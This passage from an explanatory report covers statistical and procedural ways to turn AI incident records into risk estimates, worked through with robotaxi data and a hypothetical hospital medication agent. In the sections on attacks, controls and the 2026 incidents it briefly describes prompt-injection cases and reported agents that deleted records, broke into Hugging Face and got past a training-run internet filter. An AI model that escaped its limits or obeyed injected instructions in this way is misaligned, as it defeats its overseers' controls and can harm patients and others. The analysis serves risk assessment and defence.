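Any higher rate would make the clean record even less likely. Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact limit for $n$ patients, $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. For 100 patients that is 2.95%, close to the 3% from the rule of three.

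Applied to the three cities, the rule gives these results:

| City | Driverless miles | Upper limit per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.142 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.348 | 0.22 |

Waymo's page shows a 100% reduction in all three cities, but the evidence is much stronger in some than in others. In Los Angeles, even the upper limit is less than a third of the human rate. In Austin, the conclusion depends on which interval is used. A two-sided 95% interval, which allows 2.5% for error at each end, uses 3.7 instead of 3 and would put the limit at 0.175, just above the benchmark. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two serious crashes on average over the same distance, and none about 15% of the time, so the Atlanta record alone doesn't show that Waymo's cars are safer there.

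Deaths are rarer still, so measuring their rate takes far more driving. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by RAND, a research organisation, that cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a death rate no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the same answer. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock concluded from such figures that test driving alone couldn't establish that cars were safe before they went on sale. Waymo had driven almost 275 million miles by June 2026, but over several years and with passengers. It still publishes no separate rate for deaths, because it considers the mileage too small for a reliable comparison.

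The rule works only if somebody would have noticed an event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they followed for how long. A chatbot's bad advice is easier to miss than a serious robotaxi crash, although even after a crash, Waymo needs a police report to confirm the injury and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get one. If only a share $s$ of events gets recorded, the limit rises to $3/(sE)$. For example, if an AI product has no entries in an incident database after a million uses, and databases record 1% of such harms, the limit is 300 per million. It would be 3 per million if they recorded every harm.

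Drug regulators have the same difficulty with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cites official guidance against using the rate of such reports to estimate how common a side effect is. Most AI incident records are voluntary reports too.

### Why security rates are less stable

Crash rates are useful because next month's driving will probably resemble last month's, although software updates and new cities change the rate. Attackers, unlike pedestrians, look for a system's weaknesses, and they change their methods when they find one or when a defender fixes it. A rate measured before such a change may be useless afterwards.

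Suppose a customer-support chatbot has handled a million conversations without anyone hijacking an account. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 hijackings per million conversations. Then someone discovers a message that makes the chatbot change a customer's recovery e-mail, and uses it on 5,000 accounts in one night. The calculation was correct for the earlier conversations, but it assumed that events were independent and that the rate stayed the same, and neither was true after the discovery. The false car update would be even more abrupt, because a single forged file could reach thousands of cars at once after years without an incident.

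A successful attack also attracts imitators, as happened after the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude. Defences can reduce the rate of harm, which can drop to almost nothing in the week after a company repairs a flaw. But the attackers may be trying something else or have moved on to a less protected company.

Exposure is also hard to measure. A robotaxi company can count its miles, but attempted attacks are harder to count because attackers don't disclose them and victims rarely report the ones that fail. Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms were causing data breaches more often. They used reports by Verizon, a telecommunications company that compiles security incidents from many organisations. Recorded breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 between the two years they compared, while breaches across the whole financial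 sector rose from 927 to 1,300. But the size of the firm was unknown in most of the sector's breaches, and the organisations supplying the data changed from year to year. Almost every recorded incident at a large firm was a successful breach, which suggests that failed attacks seldom reach Verizon's data. The researchers rated the question "Unclassifiable".

Mengesha and colleagues reached the same conclusion about investment scams that use deepfakes. US complaints about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Older surveys suggest that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. If that share had risen to 7.3%, complaints would have grown by the same amount even if the number of victims had not changed. Mengesha and colleagues think scam attempts probably grew faster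 than losses, which would mean that people are getting better at spotting scams, but they found no count of attempts good enough to test this.

The number of internet users is well known and hardly changes, so dividing the number of victims by it is easy. The resulting rate is useful for measuring the burden on a country, but it can't show whether defences are improving, because it can rise when criminals send more messages, even if each message is less likely to succeed. Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a crude estimate of how many people attackers targeted would be more informative. Banks, e-mail providers and AI companies are better placed than the public databases to supply one, because they can see some of the failed attempts.

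## Using incident evidence in a risk assessment

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to update patients' medication records from doctors' notes. Before switching the agent on, the hospital has to identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and severe each outcome is, and judge whether its controls are good enough. It then decides whether to go ahead, and revises the assessment as it learns more. Incident records are useful for identifying what could go wrong, but they are a poor basis for estimating how likely it is.

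### What standards and laws require

ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard from 2023, adapts the general risk-management standard ISO 31000 to AI. ISO 31000 calls for historical and current information as well as expectations about the future. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, specifically lists public incident reports among the sources for documenting the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. ISO/IEC 23894 and the NIST framework are both voluntary, and neither has a formula for turning incidents into a probability.

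Once the postponed duties in the EU's AI Act apply, providers of high-risk systems must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Article 9*. They must then estimate those risks, including under foreseeable misuse, and evaluate any others that emerge from monitoring data. The European Commission's *Article 72* describes this monitoring, in which providers actively collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release.

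Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that sign the code must look for serious incidents in external sources, including the media, research papers and incident databases. Their reports to the authorities must include the chain of events and a root-cause analysis. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that they must keep these reports for at least five years and their wider safety records for at least ten.

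| Step | ISO/IEC 23894 and NIST | AI Act, Articles 9 and 72 | General-purpose code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify scenarios | Use past and current information | Cover known and reasonably foreseeable risks | Search media, research and incident databases |
| Estimate likelihood and severity | NIST lists public incident reports as a source | Estimate risks in intended use and foreseeable misuse | Assess systemic risks |
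| Judge controls and decide | Choose and document a response to each risk | Adopt appropriate and targeted measures | Mitigate risks and report corrective actions |
| Revise | Monitor and review | Evaluate new risks found in monitoring data | Update each incident report every four weeks until the case is resolved |

Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither Article 72 nor the code's monitoring section specifies how to analyse the data. Two companies could therefore draw different conclusions from the same incidents and both comply.

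### Finding scenarios that developers leave out

The hospital can start by searching for cases that resemble its plan. The Replit deletion suggests that the agent might erase records it has permission to change. EchoLeak, the e-mail exploit against Microsoft's office assistant, suggests that someone could hide instructions for the agent in a referral letter. Neither case involved a hospital, but a similar sequence of events could happen in one.

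Documents from the model's developer are a less complete source. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Pooja Rao and colleagues collected about 460,000 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models on Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and 85% of those sections contained no substantive information, mostly because the developer had not filled in the template.

The team then compared the risks that developers named with risks from researchers, collected in the MIT AI Risk Repository, and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The table gives each category's share of the risks or harms in each source.

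| Category | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Malicious use is the clearest gap in the risks developers document. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of recorded incidents, yet developers seldom mention them. Rao and colleagues call this a blind spot and suggest that developers find human behaviour hard to predict. But the figures cover only the risks developers wrote down, and some may know of others. The comparison also includes duplicates, so a risk section that thousands of developers copied from one popular model counts thousands of times.

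Incident records also have gaps. Researchers pay far more attention than the press to socioeconomic harm, which Rao and colleagues consider justified because such harm develops slowly and is harder to trace. The hospital should therefore use both kinds of list. It should also describe the situation in which each risk could occur. For example, one developer listed "Outputs realistic faces", which could refer to many different harms, with no obvious way to prevent them.

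Some tools now do part of this search automatically. Rao and colleagues describe one, *RiskRAG* (2025), that combines other developers' model cards with cases from the AI Incident Database. A developer still has to decide which of the suggested risks apply.

### Updating an estimate

To estimate likelihood, the hospital needs its own counts of errors and updates, which it can combine with what it believed beforehand. All the numbers in this example are invented.

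Suppose a small pilot suggests about two harmful errors per 100,000 updates, though the true rate could be much lower or higher. A gamma distribution can express this belief. It spreads probability over all positive rates $\lambda$, and its two settings, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, give it a mean of $\alpha/\beta$. The hospital measures exposure in units of 100,000 updates and chooses $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. This starting belief, called a prior, has the same weight as two errors observed in 100,000 updates. It puts a 95% probability on a rate between 0.2 and 5.6.

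The agent then makes 400,000 updates, so the exposure $E$ is 4, and staff record three harmful errors, so $k$ is 3. If errors happen independently at a constant rate, the hospital can multiply the prior by the probability of this result. Leaving out constants, this gives:

$$\lambda^{\alpha-1}e^{-\beta\lambda} \times \lambda^{k}e^{-E\lambda} = \lambda^{\alpha+k-1}e^{-(\beta+E)\lambda}$$

The result is another gamma distribution. The hospital adds the new errors to $\alpha$ and the new exposure to $\beta$, which makes both equal to 5. The revised estimate is 5/5, or one harmful error per 100,000 updates, which lies between the prior estimate of 2 and the 0.75 that the new data would give alone. The prior matters less as experience grows. After four million updates, it would supply only 1/41 of the total exposure.

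This calculation assumes that staff record every harmful error. If they record only a share $s$ of them, the hospital has effectively observed fewer updates, and $E$ becomes $sE$. Suppose the hospital will accept at most two harmful errors per 100,000 updates.

| Share of errors recorded | Updated estimate per 100,000 | 95% range | Chance that the rate exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.3 to 2.0 | 3% |
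| 50% | 1.7 | 0.5 to 3.4 | 29% |
| 25% | 2.5 | 0.8 to 5.1 | 63% |
| 10% | 3.6 | 1.2 to 7.3 | 85% |

The same three recorded errors can support opposite decisions, depending on how many errors staff miss. If the records are complete, the agent is very probably within the limit, but if staff catch only a quarter of the errors, it probably isn't. If the pilot had also recorded only a quarter of its errors, the prior would be too low as well, and the estimate would rise further, to 4.0.

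To estimate $s$, the hospital could ask pharmacists to look for harmful errors without using the incident log. If they find eight and the log contains two of them, the recorded share is about 25%. With only eight cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 65%. The pharmacists may also miss the same subtle errors as everyone else, which would make the log seem more complete than it is.

The hospital needs to estimate severity separately, because a wrong dose may do nothing or may kill, depending on the drug. Public incident records can show how bad the outcome might be, but not what usually happens. To estimate that, the hospital could have doctors rate a sample of its own errors. It also shouldn't apply the same under-reporting correction to every outcome. Staff are much more likely to record a death than a mild reaction, so multiplying both counts by four would exaggerate the number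 of deaths.

### Does CORTEX measure risk?

Some researchers want to turn incident records directly into scores. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, proposed a method that sorts AI weaknesses into 29 groups and gives each a score between 0 and 1. The likelihood $L$ runs from 0 to 5 and depends on how a group ranks by number of incidents in the AI Incident Database. The impact $I$ uses the same scale and rests largely on expert judgement. The method combines them as follows:

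$$U = 1 - e^{-3LI/25}$$

It then computes a weighted sum:

$$\text{Score} = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R$$

The five other values, also between 0 and 1, represent the sensitivity of the setting ($C$), the level of regulation and oversight ($G$), technical exposure ($T$), public exposure ($E$) and the risk that remains after safeguards ($R$). For a general-purpose chatbot, the default values add 0.4375 to every score. Prompt injection has $L = 5$ and $I = 4$, so $U$ is 0.909 and the total is 0.756, which CORTEX classes as "High".

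The evidence has little effect on the formula's score. With those defaults, a weakness with a likelihood of zero still scores 0.438, and one with the highest possible likelihood and impact scores 0.770. No chatbot weakness can therefore reach the "Critical" band, which starts at 0.85, or fall into the "Minimal" band below 0.30. More oversight also raises the score, because systems with externally audited policies receive a higher value of $G$. That may make sense as a sign of high stakes, but it is odd in a score meant to measure remaining danger.

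CORTEX doesn't divide incident counts by the amount of use, so its likelihood values are open to the same objections as any raw count. The counts are also puzzling. Muhammad and colleagues say they assigned each of more than 1,200 incidents to one group, but the numbers in their table add up to 624. The table also lists 31 incidents of training-data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from, although Tuovinen and Halunen found very few real attacks of any kind.

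Muhammad and colleagues tested the scores by running simulations that varied the inputs slightly, for example by up to 10% for likelihood and impact. The scores barely changed, but an incident count could be wrong by a factor of ten, which is far more than the variations they tested. They also report that lowering $R$ from 0.60 to 0.55 raised some scores by 0.02 to 0.03, whereas the formula lowers them by 0.0075.

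Muhammad and colleagues report no comparison of CORTEX's scores with later harm, so the scores are not validated. They also acknowledge that incidents are under-reported and that expert opinion plays a role in the scores. A proper test would fix the scores in advance and check whether higher-scoring weaknesses later caused more harm per use. The harm data would need to come from outside the AI Incident Database, because otherwise the scores might pass the test just by predicting press coverage. Until such a test is done, the hospital could use the 29 groups as a checklist and ignore the scores.

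### Judging controls

Incident reports often mention what a company did afterwards. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model to extract such responses from 9,705 news articles and found some in about 6,900. They then compared the responses with an MIT taxonomy of 23 types of mitigation, derived from published frameworks, and added nine types, including court action, compensation, restrictions on a system's features and internal investigations.

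About 40% of the assigned labels belong to the new types, so the existing frameworks had left out much of what happens after an incident. Those frameworks mostly describe what a developer should do, whereas news stories also cover what courts, regulators and angry customers do.

The study can't answer the question in its title, because it records responses without measuring their effects. One of its new categories is "Avoidance and Denial", in which a company rejects responsibility for the harm. For the YouTube Kids app, where disturbing videos had reached children, the extracted "mitigations" include the removal of more than 50 channels, but also a statement that YouTube acts quickly and an apology, which doesn't filter videos. The team checked 300 classified texts by hand, which helps to show whether the labels are right but not whether the measures worked.

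The hospital has to test its own controls, but its incident log could mislead it about whether they work. Suppose it asks pharmacists to check the agent's changes. If this halves the rate of harmful errors but doubles the share that staff notice, the number of recorded errors stays the same. A manager who looks only at the log would conclude that the check had failed. Running the pharmacists' independent search before and after the check is introduced would give a fairer comparison.

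### Analysing safety and security together

A hospital's safety team may ask how an AI agent could make a mistake, while its security team asks how an intruder could get in. If the teams work separately, both could miss an attack that harms a patient by causing a wrong dose.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that grew out of Leveson's work on system safety, can connect incident evidence to a risk assessment. Analysts first identify the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They map who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. Then they list the ways a control action could be unsafe and trace the possible causes. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) turned the method into a guideline for AI, with attention to opaque systems and uncertain capabilities.

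Here the control action is the agent's change to a prescribed dose. Adding a column for hostile causes extends the hazard analysis to attacks:

| Unsafe action | Accidental cause | Hostile cause | Effect on the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't make a needed change | It overlooks a doctor's note | An attacker deletes the note | Stays on the old dose |
| It makes a wrong change | It confuses two patients | A referral letter contains hidden instructions | Gets the wrong dose |
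| It makes the change too late | Too many updates are waiting | An attacker floods it with requests | Gets another old dose in the meantime |
| It stops halfway | It crashes after removing the old entry | Ransomware locks the record | May get no dose |

Hostile and accidental causes can lead to the same unsafe action, so one control may stop both. A pharmacist who compares the new dose with the doctor's order could catch a wrong dose whether a mix-up or a hidden instruction caused it. STPA-Sec, Young and Leveson's security version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis, builds on this idea by concentrating on controlling weaknesses instead of predicting each threat. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) notes that fixing one weakness may reduce several threats.

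The security team, in turn, needs to add a column for physical harm to its threat analysis. Analysts typically start with an asset, such as the agent's password, and work out what a thief could do with it. The team might rank the theft of records first because of privacy law. With the new column, it might rank a small unauthorised change to one dose above the theft of a thousand old addresses.

Controls can also conflict. Suppose the hospital's security software locks the medication system whenever the agent makes an unusual number of changes. This would limit the damage from a hijacked or malfunctioning agent. But if dozens of patients arrive after a train crash, the agent would have good reason to make that many changes, and the lock would keep doctors from seeing current prescriptions and allergies. An emergency password that opens any record would restore their access, but a thief could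 use it too.

A better design would block further changes by the agent but leave the records readable. Doctors could still enter urgent prescriptions by hand, under their own names, and someone would review those entries the next day. This would reduce the conflict but not remove it, because staff under pressure may type the wrong dose and a thief could still use a doctor's account. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes a method by Pereira and colleagues that combines STPA with a NIST guide to threats and automatically looks for such conflicts between pairs of constraints. The hospital still has to decide which danger is worse in each conflict the software finds.

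### Decisions after the 2026 incidents

Incidents can change a decision even when nobody can calculate how often they happen. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some reinforcement-learning training, in which a model earns rewards for successful behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks and covered training of OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

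OpenAI's changes didn't prevent another escape. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press links the wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, agents went beyond their limits, which is a reason to doubt the controls.

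It was reasonable to base these decisions on a few events. A developer that relies on a closed test environment is claiming that agents can't get out, and one escape disproves that claim, however many earlier tests ran without trouble. But such evidence helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI had kept testing after the June alert. Public criticism may also have influenced the later pauses, though outsiders can't tell how much.

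In September, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. The burden is on the developer to show that a run is safe. Reviewers can use past incidents to test the argument. If it depends on an internet filter, for example, they can ask what has changed since an agent got past one. The main weakness is that the developer writes the case and may select favourable evidence, so an independent reviewer needs access to the incident records too.

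The hospital would also have to revise its assessment when something important changes. If the supplier replaces the agent's model, the 400,000 earlier updates may be weaker evidence about the new version. A simple way to discount them is to halve both gamma settings, from 5 to 2.5. The estimate stays at one error per 100,000 updates, but the 95% range widens to between 0.2 and 2.6, so the hospital would be less confident that the agent is within its limit. How much to discount the old data is a judgement, and a completely redesigned agent might justify starting again.

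### Events without a precedent

The main objection to this approach is that past incidents can't reveal a catastrophe of a kind that has never happened. A new model may have abilities that no earlier one had, but the gamma calculation assumes that future agents will resemble past ones. Even a long record without an incident may not be very reassuring about the worst outcomes, because a single event could be unacceptable.

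Catastrophes often have less serious precursors. Suppose three independent safeguards each fail in one of every 100 dangerous situations. Across a million dangerous situations, all three would fail together about once, but exactly two would fail about 300 times. An organisation that investigated those 300 near misses could repair the safeguards before the disaster. But Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses. The calculation also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If two of them use the same language model, one misleading message could defeat both, and the expected warnings might never appear.

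Capability tests can provide evidence before even a near miss occurs. Evaluators can give a model a dangerous task under controlled conditions and see whether it succeeds, which can reveal a new ability before it harms anyone outside the laboratory. But a test shows what a model can do, not how often it will do it in ordinary use. A failed attempt is weak evidence of safety if a better prompt or more time would have led to success. Testers also look for failures they can anticipate, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that real use may produce others. The Hugging Face breach showed that testing dangerous abilities can also cause harm.

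The third reply comes from scenario models such as STPA, which start with an outcome to prevent and work backwards. They can be used even if there is no past example and no component has failed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) stresses that each AI system might operate exactly as its developers trained it and still contribute to a hazard. For instance, an agent that acts within seconds may finish before its human supervisor has read the first alert, so supervision fails even though both are working normally.

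*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses the method to derive rules for advanced models. One rule requires safeguards to match or exceed a model's actual capabilities at all times. If they fall short, the operator's system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model may do. The rule also covers abilities that have never caused an incident, but applying it requires measuring those abilities, so it is subject to the limits of capability tests.

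Scenario models also depend on the people who draw them. If the hospital's analysts forget that the agent can e-mail a pharmacy, they won't ask what happens when it sends the wrong prescription there. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely its scenarios are. The hospital might be able to block the agent's e-mail cheaply without knowing the odds. But if a control is expensive and nobody has seen the disaster it is meant to prevent, the hospital would have to decide how much to spend without a reliable estimate of how likely that disaster is.
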